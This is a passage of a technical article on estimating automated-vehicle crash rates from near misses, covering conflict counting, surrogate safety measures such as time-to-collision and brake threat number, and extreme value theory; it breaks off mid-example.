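# Estimating Crash Rates from Near Misses in Automated Driving, and the Lessons for Forecasting Rare AI Behaviour

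## Near misses as a substitute for counting crashes

Road safety engineers usually judge how dangerous a junction, driver or vehicle is by counting crashes. Crashes are rare, so this takes years, and since the 1960s engineers have looked for more frequent events that would let them estimate the crash rate sooner. They usually choose near misses, in which road users come close to crashing but don't make contact. In the modern method, engineers measure how close each encounter came to a crash, then use extreme value theory to estimate how often an encounter should end in one. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that models the largest or smallest values in data and extrapolates beyond them. Researchers have applied the method to automated vehicles, which makers and regulators must judge before many crashes have happened. Traffic engineers have worked for longer than AI developers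 on a problem the two groups share, since the AI behaviour that worries developers most may be too rare to appear in tests.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Suppose a vehicle has driven n miles without a fatal crash. Nobody can read its true rate F, in fatal crashes per mile, off that record, because a clean record fits any rate that is low enough. What a statistician can ask is how high F could be before the clean record became surprising. If every mile carries the same chance F of a fatal crash, the chance of getting through n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is very nearly e^(−nF). By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting e^(−nF) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives nF = 2.996, or near enough

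F = 3/n.

After n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n per mile. Showing that a rate lies below F therefore takes about 3/F miles without an event.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applies this calculation to the American death rate. Crashes killed 32,719 people on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive that far without killing anyone, which would take a hundred of them about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If there were one death, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles.

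All this driving would give only an upper bound on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculated, a tester would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer vehicle would take even longer, because there would be fewer deaths to count. Counting is much more practical for milder events. Americans report 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough to show that a vehicle's rate is no higher than the human one. Google's test fleet, part of the project that later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015 and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal.

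In December 2025, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list asked, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, why the test fleet should be limited to a hundred cars. The contributor calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and large fleets do make counting crashes more practical. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads is hardly a test any more, because the public is exposed to the crash risk before the count has measured it.

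An automated vehicle here means one that drives and monitors the road itself, so nobody inside has to supervise it. Engineers grade automation on a five-level scale from the standards body SAE, described in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022). At levels 1 and 2, the car may control its speed, following distance and lane position, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in when something goes wrong. From level 3 up, the system monitors the road. A level 3 car may still need a human to take over, a level 4 car can drive without human help within set conditions, and a level 5 car can do so anywhere. The RAND figures concern level 5, so their benchmark is the death rate for all American driving.

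Software updates make the counting problem worse. In 3/n, n is the number of miles driven by one system with one crash rate, and a new release may have a different rate. It may brake earlier for pedestrians but misread a road layout that the old version handled well. Some of the evidence from the old miles surely carries over, but the formula doesn't account for how much, so a cautious assessor will start again from zero. Åsljung writes that driving the full distance before every release "does not scale well".

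### Conflicts and the severity pyramid

When there are too few crashes to count, an obvious alternative is to count near misses. Traffic engineers call a near miss a traffic conflict if it would have ended in a crash had no one braked, steered or accelerated. This definition excludes some encounters that most people would call near misses. If a cyclist clears a crossing half a second before a lorry comes through, and neither changed speed, they were never on course to collide. Engineers use surrogate measures, computed from the road users' movements, to express how close an encounter came to a crash. One is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present course and speed. For the cyclist and the lorry, an engineer would use post-encroachment time, the time between one leaving a spot and the other arriving there.

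Davis, Hourdos and Xiong point out in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that the idea of a conflict is awkward because it is counterfactual. An observer can't see the crash that would have happened and has to infer it.

Perkins and Harris (1967) were the first to count near misses routinely, in *Traffic conflict characteristics*, a report from the General Motors research laboratories. Psychologists had already used "critical incidents" in the 1950s to study pilots and air traffic controllers. An early account, *traffic conflict technique accident prediction method*, describes how observers at a road intersection tabulated evasive manoeuvres, taking a brake light or a lane change as the sign of one. They could record hundreds in a day at a busy junction.

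Brake lights are an unreliable sign of a near miss. Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, note that a roadside observer can hardly tell a driver who brakes out of caution from one who brakes to escape, and that in some critical situations nobody takes evasive action. A driver who never saw the other car, for example, will not brake. In 1977, researchers from several countries met in Oslo and agreed on a definition that does not rely on brake lights: two or more road users approach each other so closely, in space and time, that they risk colliding if their movements stay the same.

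Researchers at Lund University were meanwhile developing a technique that graded conflicts as well as counting them. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018) gives the rules for observers. An encounter qualifies only if the two road users are on a collision course. When the first of them begins to brake or swerve, the observer estimates that person's speed and how many seconds remained before the two would have collided. A chart converts these estimates into a severity level, and everything above level 26 ranks as serious.

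The grading of near misses should include speed as well as time, because a faster car must brake harder to stop when the time left before a collision is the same. A car travelling at 36 km/h, 1.5 seconds from a collision, has 15 metres in which to stop. This requires braking at 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. At 72 km/h, the same 1.5 seconds requires 6.7 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. The first Swedish version used only time, with a limit of 1.5 seconds. According to Davis and colleagues, speed was added because of the attempt to extend the method from towns to rural junctions.

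Hydén, whose work underlies much of the Swedish technique, drew traffic events as a pyramid in 1987. Ordinary encounters form the broad base. Above them are potential conflicts, slight conflicts, serious conflicts and then crashes, which rise from damage only, through slight and severe injury, to fatal crashes at the tip. The pyramid comes from Heinrich, a writer on industrial accidents, who conjectured that the layers keep stable proportions to one another. If they do, anyone who knows the proportions can count the events in a low layer and calculate the number in a higher one.

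The pyramid treats nearness to a crash and risk of injury as a single scale of severity, a problem Laureshyn and Várhelyi recognise. A bump in a car park is a crash but almost never hurts anybody, while a cyclist narrowly missed by a fast lorry has been in far greater danger without a crash. Grading events by speed partly solves this, but doesn't address the larger assumption that the proportions between the pyramid's levels stay constant.

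### A fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts

The engineer Ezra Hauer wrote that assumption down in 1982 as an equation, which Davis and colleagues give in this form:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio.

The ratio is the chance that a conflict ends in a crash. An engineer works it out once, at places with good crash records, and after that only needs to count conflicts.

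A real case comes from the Federal Highway Administration's *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (1985), for which the engineers Migletz, Glauz and Bauer sent observers to 46 intersections around Kansas City in the summer of 1982. At the corner of Holmes and 75th Street the observers counted 1,386 conflicts a day between vehicles going in the same direction, the commonest sort being a driver who has to slow for the car ahead. At the comparable intersections used for calibration, the average was 1.308 crashes for every million conflicts of this type. So the expected number of crashes is

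1,386 × 1.308 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0018 per day,

and over the 209 days from Monday to Thursday in a year, the only days the observers covered, 0.38.

The police recorded four crashes that year. If the true rate were 0.38 a year, a year with four or more crashes would occur about once in 1,600 years. The site's own history gave a somewhat closer estimate of 0.67 a year, based on two crashes in the previous three years, but that was also far below four.

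A single near miss proves little, but Migletz and his colleagues gathered enough data to see the general pattern. Their observers spent four days at each intersection, from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., and recorded 64,210 usable conflicts. Three years of police reports listed 1,292 crashes. The engineers excluded crashes that happened at night, at weekends, on wet roads or without a second vehicle, and those that matched no conflict type, which left 319, or about seven per intersection. They then calculated a separate ratio of crashes to conflicts for each type of conflict and each class of intersection.

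| Type of conflict | Intersections | Crashes per million conflicts | Standard deviation between sites, as % of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Signals, heavy traffic | 1.4 | 105 |
| Same direction | Signals, medium traffic | 2.7 | 139 |
| Same direction, left turn | No signals, medium traffic | 15 | 212 |
| Opposing left turn | Signals, heavy traffic | 671 | 149 |
| Opposing left turn | Signals, medium traffic | 185 | 101 |
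| Opposing left turn | No signals, medium traffic | 212 | 138 |
| Crossing straight through | No signals, medium traffic | 735 | 148 |
| Crossing straight through | No signals, light traffic | 489 | 62 |

The ratio differs about 500-fold between the mildest and most dangerous types of conflict, so the total number of conflicts is almost useless as a measure of safety. An engineer can fix this by counting each type separately. The variation between sites, shown in the last column, is harder to fix. In seven of the eight rows, it is larger than the average that the sites are supposed to share.

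Chance explains some of that spread, because the counts are small, but not all of it. One of the busy intersections with signals had 29 opposing-left-turn conflicts a day. The ratio for its class implies about 12 such crashes in three years, but the police recorded none, which would happen by chance about once in 200,000 tries. This intersection had left-turn lanes on every approach, while the one with the most such crashes, 25 in three years, had no left-turn lanes. The two intersections evidently had different kinds of conflict, even though observers recorded them under the same category.

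Some types of crash had very few matching conflicts. At intersections with signals, 89 of the 244 usable crashes involved a vehicle driving straight across the path of traffic from the side, which can only happen when somebody runs a red light. Yet in four days at 26 intersections, observers saw just 14 conflicts with cross traffic from the right. Migletz and his colleagues put the ratio very roughly at 10,000 crashes per million conflicts, or one in a hundred, and gave up on estimating it properly. An engineer who relied on conflict counts at those intersections would have overlooked more than a third of the crashes.

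British figures vary just as widely. *The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, a thesis from the University of Nottingham, reports one crash for every 125 conflicts among vehicles turning right out of the minor road at urban T-junctions, and one for every 275 at those junctions overall. Older and Spicer had found one in 2,000 at intersections on rural dual carriageways. These ratios are all far higher than the American same-direction figures. Much of the gap must come from differences in how each team defined a conflict, so it is risky to apply a ratio from one study to another.

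### What counts as a valid substitute

Even so, the method passed the test its American sponsors cared about most. Migletz and his colleagues picked eight intersections at random, recalculated the ratios from the other 38, and used them to forecast the eight intersections' crashes for 1982. The eight intersections had 20 crashes that year. The forecast from conflicts was 18.20, and averaging the previous three years of crashes gave 19.64.

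The agreement is less impressive than it looks. More than half of the conflict-based total came from left turns at two intersections. The method forecast 3.9 crashes at one, where there were 9, and 6.5 at the other, where there were 2, so the errors nearly cancelled. A count of 20 also has a chance error of about 4.5, its square root, so a forecast of 16 or 24 would also have been consistent with it. When the engineers compared the forecasts for each of the 16 combinations of site and conflict type, those based on crash history were closer in nine, those based on conflicts were closer in six, and one was a tie.

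Conflict counts can still help a highway department that has few crash records for a junction. The Federal Highway Administration study found no detectable difference in accuracy or precision between an estimate from four days of observation, using crash-to-conflict ratios from similar junctions, and one from three years of crash records. The two estimates can also be combined by weighting each by the inverse of its variance. For left turns at Troost and 75th Street, the conflicts gave 6.5 crashes a year with a variance of 20.4, and the crash history gave 3.3 with a variance of 4.3; together they give 3.9 with a variance of 3.6, a modest improvement on the history alone.

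Most earlier researchers had instead tested the technique by asking whether junctions with more conflicts also had more crashes, and their results were inconsistent. Davis and colleagues cite studies from the mid-1980s in which crashes rose with conflicts, fell with them, or showed no relation. In Kansas City, the correlation between conflicts and crashes was statistically significant in three of eight comparisons and negative in two. Traffic volume, which is easy to measure with a rubber tube across the road, was significantly correlated with crashes in five.

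Hauer thought correlation was the wrong test, and the Kansas City data support him. If the ratio of crashes to same-direction conflicts were identical at all the busy intersections with signals, and known exactly, the expected crashes over three years would average about 0.9 per site, with a standard deviation between sites of about 0.23. But chance alone gives a count with an expectation of 0.9 a standard deviation of about 0.95. The expected correlation is therefore only around 0.24, which is too weak to detect with 12 sites. A weak correlation doesn't prove that the method fails, but it is hardly evidence that the method works.

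Hauer and Garder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, proposed a replacement definition of validity and the statistics for measuring it. As Songchitruksa and Tarko summarise their view, a method should be judged by how well it estimates expected crashes, and the most valid method is the unbiased one with the smallest variance. Validity then depends on the ratio of crashes to conflicts, which engineers must be able to estimate precisely and which must stay stable from one place or period to the next. In Kansas City, engineers could not estimate the ratio precisely, and it was not stable.

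Observers were another source of error. Songchitruksa and Tarko distinguish between one observer judging the same event differently on different days and two observers disagreeing about it on the same day. The Swedish response was to train observers. Laureshyn and Várhelyi prescribe a full week's course and point to calibration studies in which trained people judged speeds and distances consistently, though they add that the skill fades without practice. A steady bias does little harm when a team uses its own ratio of crashes to conflicts, because a team that logs twice as many conflicts as another will also calculate a ratio half as large, and its forecasts will come out the same. The bias does harm when another team uses that ratio with its own counts. Even a perfect observer's data would be noisy, since conflicts occur irregularly. In one set of 15-minute counts that Songchitruksa and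 Tarko cite, the standard deviation ranged from 73% to 685% of the mean, depending on the type of conflict.

Video has since replaced much of the observers' work. The unstable ratio is harder to fix, because it depends on the roads and the drivers, so training observers won't remove it. One remedy is to count only serious conflicts, which are closer to crashes in the pyramid and so should occur in a steadier ratio to them. The Swedes did this, and it seems to have helped. But even Laureshyn and Várhelyi describe its accuracy inconsistently. They write in one place that serious conflicts convert into expected crashes "with a reasonable accuracy", and in another that the conversion "is not very accurate".

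Counting only severe conflicts brings back the original problem, because they are also rare. Migletz and his colleagues found so few conflicts with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision in the United States that they called the chances of a reliable ratio "quite bleak". In Sweden, 30 hours of observation at a site once produced enough serious conflicts for an analysis, but more recent work found 75 to 80 hours barely enough because the roads had become safer. Mild conflicts are common but only loosely related to crashes, so a stricter severity threshold strengthens the relation but requires longer observation.

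The fixed ratio has a more basic defect for automated vehicles, because it comes from crash records and a new vehicle has none. Its maker also cannot simply use the ratio for human drivers. Davis and colleagues show in their causal model that the ratio depends on evasive action, meaning how often and how well the people involved brake or steer in time. A computer that reacts faster than a person, or fails to react to something a person would notice, will turn a different share of its conflicts into crashes.

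Extreme value methods try to get the ratio from the near misses alone. They treat a crash as the far end of the scale used to measure near misses, and use how quickly encounters become rarer towards that end to estimate how many result in a crash. According to Davis and colleagues, Campbell and others first proposed this in 1996, using measurements of how closely drivers followed the car ahead, but their fitted curves gave a crash a probability of exactly zero. Ten years later, Songchitruksa and Tarko applied the approach to vehicles crossing at intersections. They wanted to estimate each site's crash rate from camera recordings, without any crash history.

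## Measuring how close an encounter came to a crash

To extrapolate from near misses to crashes, an engineer has to choose a surrogate measure and know its crash boundary, which is the value at which a crash happens or becomes unavoidable. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 35 measures, many of them variants of the five below. In the table, "gap" is the distance from bumper to bumper and "closing speed" is how much faster the car behind is going.

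| Measure | Formula | Crash boundary | Encounters it can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | gap ÷ closing speed | 0, at contact | Road users on a collision course |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | time the second user arrives − time the first one left | 0, when one arrives just as the other leaves | Crossing paths, after the event |
| Time headway | gap ÷ speed of the car behind | 0, at contact | Following in the same lane |
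| Required deceleration | (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap) | The most the brakes can deliver | Following, or approaching something stationary |
| Brake threat number (BTN) | required deceleration ÷ braking capacity | 1, when braking can no longer prevent a crash | Following, or approaching something stationary |

### Five basic measures

TTC changes from moment to moment, so analysts usually record its lowest value in each encounter. TTC works well when one car follows another, but at a junction it often has no value, because two vehicles whose paths cross are on a collision course only if they would reach the crossing point at the same time. Borsos, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, analysed two days of video from a junction with traffic lights in Minsk. In 792 encounters, a vehicle turned left in front of oncoming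 traffic. Their software could calculate a TTC for 194 of these, and only 15 came within 3 seconds of a collision.

PET has no such gap, because analysts calculate it from what the road users did, not from a prediction. They can't calculate it until the encounter is over, though. PET can also miss a narrow escape. If a driver brakes hard, stops just short of a cyclist and then waits for the road to clear, the PET will be long and the encounter will look safe.

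Time headway leaves out the speed of the car in front. A driver travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a gap of 20 metres has a headway of 0.8 seconds, whether the car ahead is moving at the same speed or has stopped. Åsljung treats headway as a measure of exposure, meaning how vulnerable the driver would be if something sudden happened. That makes it useful for road rules, and several countries base tailgating fines on it, but most short headways don't lead to a near miss or a crash.

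Required deceleration is the braking rate that brings the closing speed to zero within the available gap. A car that closes at speed v and brakes at a rate a uses up v²/2a of the gap before the closing speed reaches zero. Setting that distance equal to the gap d gives a = v²/2d. If the car in front is braking too, the engineer adds its deceleration, which is correct as long as that car keeps moving. Dividing the required deceleration by the maximum the brakes can achieve gives the brake threat number (BTN). At a BTN of 1 or more, braking alone will not prevent the crash. Steering still might, and Westhofen and colleagues describe a steer threat number that applies the same idea to sideways acceleration.

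### Two cars in opposite order

These measures can disagree about which of two encounters was closer to a crash. Suppose car A approaches a stopped car at 40 m/s (144 km/h) and is 100 metres away. Car B approaches another stopped car at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and is 5 metres away. Then

Car A: TTC = 100/40 = 2.5 s; required deceleration = 40²/(2 × 100) = 8 m/s²

Car B: TTC = 5/5 = 1 s; required deceleration = 5²/(2 × 5) = 2.5 m/s².

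If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², roughly what a dry road allows, car A has a BTN of 1.0 and car B has a BTN of about 0.31. Car A is therefore closer to a crash by BTN, even though car B is closer by TTC.

BTN gives the better ranking here. The driver of car A must brake as hard as the car allows, starting now. The driver of car B can do nothing for another 0.69 seconds, brake fully, and still stop in time. For a stationary obstacle, the two measures have a simple relation:

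BTN = v / (2 × braking capacity × TTC).

Braking alone therefore can't prevent a crash once TTC falls below v divided by twice the braking capacity. This limit is 2.5 seconds at 40 m/s and 0.31 seconds at 5 m/s, so no single TTC separates the dangerous encounters from the harmless ones. An analyst who used the common threshold of 1.5 seconds would keep car B and discard car A.

Even an ordinary stop can produce a low TTC. A driver who brakes at a gentle 2 m/s² and stops one metre behind a queue is still moving at 2 m/s when the bumpers are two metres apart. The TTC at that moment is 1 second, and the BTN is about 0.13. City traffic must contain a great many of these stops, so a data set of low TTCs will be full of them.

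### What extrapolation needs

Åsljung also used surrogate measures to guide a computer search through simulated traffic towards failures. The choice of measure mattered less there than in extrapolation, because a search only requires encounters to be ranked in the right order. Extreme value theory uses the values themselves, so a measure that stretches or compresses part of the scale changes the shape of the fitted tail and therefore the estimated crash rate.

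The measure should therefore be continuous, so that a slightly closer encounter gets a slightly more extreme value. TTC fails this requirement when two cars narrowly miss each other. They were never on a collision course, so they have no TTC, though a tiny change in speed might have given them one of half a second. A tailgater may also crash as soon as the car in front brakes, but while both cars hold the same steady speed, TTC is infinite and BTN is zero, however small the gap. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that such states are not conflicts and so never enter the tail that analysts extrapolate from. Åsljung recommends choosing a measure that gives a value above zero to every situation with a potential for failure.

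A given value should also mean the same thing in different encounters, but cars A and B show that this is not true of TTC. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) give other examples in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*. A TTC of 3 seconds may be dangerous on a motorway but normal for a driver slowing towards a city junction. A PET of 2 seconds is risky between cars but common between cyclists. An analyst who pools these encounters is fitting one curve to data in which the same value can represent different levels of danger.

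The crash boundary can be either the crash itself or the point where it becomes unavoidable. TTC, PET and headway reach zero at contact. BTN reaches 1 earlier, at the last moment when braking could prevent the crash. Time to brake, the number of seconds the driver can wait before braking fully, reaches zero at that same moment. It is zero for car A and the 0.69 seconds above for car B. A boundary at the unavoidable point takes account of speed and brakes, and *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that it gave more robust estimates in field tests.

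Reaching such a boundary does not always lead to a crash, because the driver may swerve or the other car may speed up and get out of the way. Åsljung found that in simulated cut-ins, where another vehicle moves into the lane ahead, a BTN that assumed both vehicles would keep their current acceleration gave four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from what they did. An estimate based on the predictive BTN may therefore put the crash rate much too high. Overestimating the rate is safer than underestimating it, but it could cause a good vehicle to fail its assessment.

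The boundary also depends on road conditions. If rain cuts car A's braking capacity from 8 to 5 m/s², its BTN rises from 1.0 to 1.6 with no change in speed or distance. Analysts seldom know how much grip the tyres have at each moment. The crash potential index, which Westhofen and colleagues also review, accounts for this by treating braking capacity as a probability distribution and calculating the chance that the required deceleration exceeds the car's capacity.

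### Changing speeds and crossing paths

Several newer measures each correct one of the assumptions behind TTC. Modified TTC, as *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) defines it, assumes that each vehicle keeps its current acceleration instead of its current speed. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the leader starts braking at 4 m/s². At that instant the closing speed is zero, so ordinary TTC is infinite, while modified TTC is √(2 × 20/4), or about 3.2 seconds. Modified TTC detects the danger sooner, but it assumes that a driver who has just started braking will keep braking at the same rate.

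Analysts can use T2 for road users who narrowly miss being on a collision course. It is the predicted time until the second road user reaches the point where their paths cross, and it is calculated until the first has cleared that point. On a collision course, T2 equals TTC. When the first road user clears the crossing point, the last T2 value equals the PET if the second keeps to the predicted speed. In Minsk, Borsos and colleagues could calculate T2 for all 792 left-turn encounters, four times as many as for TTC. They argue that the extra encounters are relevant because drivers often brake or swerve as if they were on a collision course even when they aren't. They concluded that analysts can use T2 in place of TTC, but with a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold makes sense because a crossing with a short T2 may still have had a small safety margin.

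Two-dimensional TTC uses the outlines of the vehicles instead of the gap between them along a lane. A computer moves both outlines forward along their predicted courses and records when they first overlap. Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, showed that the usual TTC is a special case of this calculation. In their simulations, the one-dimensional version was off by about 20% when TTC was below 1.5 seconds and by as much as 300% above that. The error is smallest among the closest encounters, which helps extrapolation, but it can still put many encounters on the wrong side of a threshold.

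The two-dimensional version also lets researchers study lane changes. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) used it to compare lane changes by drivers who had just come upon a crash with ordinary lane changes. The minimum was below 2 seconds in 41% of the lane changes near a crash, against 16% of ordinary mandatory lane changes and 9% of discretionary ones. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) extends the outlines to road boundaries, so that a car heading for a kerb counts as a near miss even with no other vehicle nearby. The method still relies on a simple prediction of how vehicles will move in the next few moments, which may understate the risk when someone swerves violently.

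### Closeness is not severity

None of these measures gives any idea of how badly people would have been hurt. To add that, engineers borrow Delta-V from crash reconstruction, where investigators have used it since the 1970s. It is the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash. For two vehicles that meet head to tail and move off together, the change for vehicle 1 is

Delta-V₁ = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂),

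where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. The lighter vehicle gets the larger change, which is one reason why a collision with a lorry is so much worse for the people in the car.

Westhofen and colleagues cite a rule from Joksch that connects Delta-V to the chance of a death in a crash between two vehicles:

P(fatal) ≈ (Delta-V / 31.74 m/s)⁴.

If car A hit a stopped car of equal mass without braking, its Delta-V would be 20 m/s and the chance of a death would be about 16%. If car B did the same, its Delta-V would be 2.5 m/s and the chance of a death would be about one in 26,000. Car A's speed is eight times car B's, but the chance of a death is about 4,000 times as high.

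Few drivers hit anything without braking, so the Delta-V at the start of a near miss usually overstates how severe a crash would be. One correction, called conflict severity, subtracts the speed that emergency braking would remove in the time available. For car A, it subtracts 8 m/s² × 2.5 s = 20 m/s, which lowers Delta-V by 10 m/s and leaves 10 m/s. This is still too high, because car A could stop just in time. The calculation allows 2.5 seconds of braking, which is how long the car would take to cover the 100 metres at constant speed, but a braking car would take 5 seconds. Laureshyn, De Ceunynck and colleagues (2017), in *In search of the severity dimension of traffic events*, developed an "Extended Delta-V" that combines closeness and the likely severity of the crash in one number.

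Severity matters for automated vehicles because Kalra and Paddock's benchmark was a death rate. An estimate based only on TTC or BTN counts a tap on the bumper the same as a fatal crash. Åsljung leaves severity measures to future work, and *Learning from geometry-aware near misses* estimates only how often crashes occur.

### Errors near the boundary

All these formulas depend on measured positions and speeds, and an error of a given size matters most in the closest encounters. If a sensor puts the obstacle one metre too near, car A's TTC falls by 1%, but car B's falls by 20%, from 1 second to 0.8, because its gap is only five metres. Errors in speed are worse for BTN, which depends on the square of the speed. Overestimating car A's speed by 5% raises its BTN from 1.0 to 1.10, which wrongly implies that braking could not have prevented a crash when the driver had just enough room to stop.

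Very few encounters are near the boundary, so each one also strongly influences the extrapolation. The lowest T2 in Minsk was 0.06 seconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 60 centimetres in that time, so a modest error in locating a bumper could account for the entire value. Taking the lowest value in each encounter makes this worse, since that value often has the largest downward error.

Tracking software is least reliable in these moments. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, explain that programs tend to lose road users, or swap their identities, where two of them meet and negotiate who goes first. A system can score well on standard detection tests and still break up the tracks an analyst most needs. This may create a false conflict or hide a real one. Smoothing the tracks removes false peaks in speed and acceleration, though heavy smoothing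 could presumably also flatten the peak from a real emergency stop. PET is less sensitive to tracking errors, which is a good reason to use it at junctions despite its other faults.

Relying on an automated vehicle's own sensors for the data creates an additional problem. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not brake or record a near miss, so its log will look safe even though its perception failed. To find such cases, a tester needs a separate and dependable set of reference sensors, as Åsljung notes of missed objects generally.

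### Conflicts as extremes for their context

Jiao and colleagues define a conflict as an encounter that is unusually close for its context, rather than looking for a measure that means the same thing everywhere. A computer first learns to describe the context from information such as vehicle speeds, road layout and weather. It then estimates how much room road users normally leave each other in that context, and calculates how extreme the observed distance is. A conflict of intensity 1,000, for example, is so close that it occurs once in 1,000 interactions of the same kind. Existing measures are special cases of this approach. An analyst who uses a fixed TTC threshold in effect treats closing speed as the whole context and assumes that the safe gap grows in proportion to it.

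The method was trained on lane changes on German motorways and tested on near-crashes from an American study of 100 cars in everyday driving. It gave effective warnings and covered many types of conflict, even though the roads and drivers differed from those in the training data. This is good evidence that context can replace a long list of hand-picked thresholds.

The method is less clearly suited to extrapolation. Its scale measures how rare an encounter is, which is not quite the same as how dangerous it is. If most drivers on a motorway follow too closely, close following there will look normal. The scale also has no fixed point at which crashes begin. An encounter that happens once in 100,000 interactions might be a crash at a busy junction and a comfortable miss on a quiet road. An engineer would still need a physical measure such as BTN to locate that boundary.

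## Calculating a crash rate from the tail of near misses

Once an engineer has a measure and a crash boundary, they pick out the closest encounters, fit a curve to them, extend the curve to the boundary and calculate how often an encounter should reach it. Small choices in these steps can change the estimated crash rate tenfold.

### From near misses to crashes per year

The standard formulas of extreme value theory describe unusually large values. A TTC is dangerous when it is small, so the engineer first negates it. A TTC of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5 and one of 0.4 seconds becomes −0.4, which means a larger number now indicates a closer encounter. The crash boundary stays at 0. BTN and required deceleration already rise with danger and need no change.

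The engineer then decides which encounters count as extreme. One option, block maxima, divides the recording into equal periods and keeps only the closest encounter in each. Orsini's *A Conflict-Based Approach for Road Safety Analysis* used one-day blocks for rear-end near misses on Italian motorways. The alternative, peaks over threshold, keeps every encounter beyond a chosen value, such as a TTC below 1.5 seconds. Block maxima discard useful data, because a day with five narrow escapes contributes only one of them. They also include the closest encounter from a quiet day, which may not be extreme. A threshold avoids both problems, but the engineer has to choose its value.

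Each way of sampling has its own distribution. For block maxima it is the generalized extreme value distribution,

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

which is the chance that the largest value in a block is no greater than x. For peaks over threshold it is the generalized Pareto distribution,

H(x) = 1 − [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ),

which is the chance that a value already beyond the threshold u is no greater than x. The location μ says where the block maxima are centred, the scale σ says how spread out the values are, and the shape ξ says how fast the tail thins.

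Engineers use these two distributions because of a mathematical result similar to the one behind the bell curve. The average of many independent observations tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of where the observations came from. Similarly, if the largest of many independent observations settles into a stable pattern as the blocks grow, that pattern must be a generalized extreme value distribution. In that case, as the threshold rises, the excesses over it tend towards a generalized Pareto distribution with the same shape parameter. An engineer therefore doesn't need to know the distribution of ordinary traffic encounters. But the result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't establish whether a one-day block is long enough or a threshold of 1.5 seconds is extreme enough.

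The shape parameter, ξ, matters most for extrapolation. If ξ is zero, the generalized Pareto tail is exponential, so each further tenth of a second removes the same proportion of the remaining encounters. If ξ is positive, the tail thins more slowly than an exponential and never ends. If ξ is negative, it thins faster and stops at a finite point, u − σ/ξ, beyond which the fitted probability is zero.

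To get the crash rate, the engineer puts the crash boundary c into the fitted formula and multiplies by the number of events in a year:

block maxima: crashes per year = blocks per year × [1 − G(c)]

peaks over threshold: crashes per year = near misses beyond u per year × [1 + ξ(c − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

If the recording lasted less than a year, the engineer scales the result up in proportion. This assumes the recorded days were typical, so four dry weekdays of video can only support an estimate for a year of dry weekdays.

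Extending the curve to a crash is somewhat artificial. A recorded TTC can't be negative, so a negated TTC can't exceed zero. The fitted curve may still continue past zero, and engineers treat any value above zero as a crash. Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, point out that a continuous curve gives no probability to exactly zero, where all the recorded crashes would be. They therefore leave crashes out when they fit the curve, as Orsini also does.

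### Independence and the choice of threshold

Both distributions assume independent observations. If one car brakes hard and four behind it do the same, the log may contain four near misses with a single cause. Arun, Haque and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *How many are enough?*, which used video from three junctions in Brisbane. When more than three successive values beyond a preliminary threshold occurred within five seconds, they kept only the most extreme one.

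The threshold has to be high enough to exclude ordinary encounters, which distort the tail, but low enough to leave enough encounters to fit. Engineers usually choose it from graphs. If a generalized Pareto distribution holds above one threshold, it should hold with the same shape above every higher one, and the average excess should change linearly with the threshold. Engineers therefore refit the curve at many thresholds and look for the range where the estimated shape stays stable.

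Choosing a threshold takes judgement, and doing it for many sites takes a long time. Orsini had 19 motorway sections, so used a program to test whether the drift in the fitted parameters looked like random noise, and took the highest threshold that passed. The chosen thresholds still ranged from 0.41 to 1.37 seconds, and the number of near misses beyond them ranged from 163 to 11,989. For one section, the same year of radar data gave an estimate of 0.03 rear-end crashes a year with block maxima and 0.66 with peaks over threshold.

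### One set of near misses, four crash rates

Suppose a junction has 8,000 encounters a year with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. The threshold u is −1.5 and the crash boundary is 0, so an encounter has to go 1.5 seconds past the threshold to become a crash. Suppose also that the fitted scale is 0.3 seconds. Then (0 − u)/σ = 1.5/0.3 = 5, and the chance that one of these encounters is a crash is

[1 + 5ξ]^(−1/ξ), or e^(−5) if ξ = 0.

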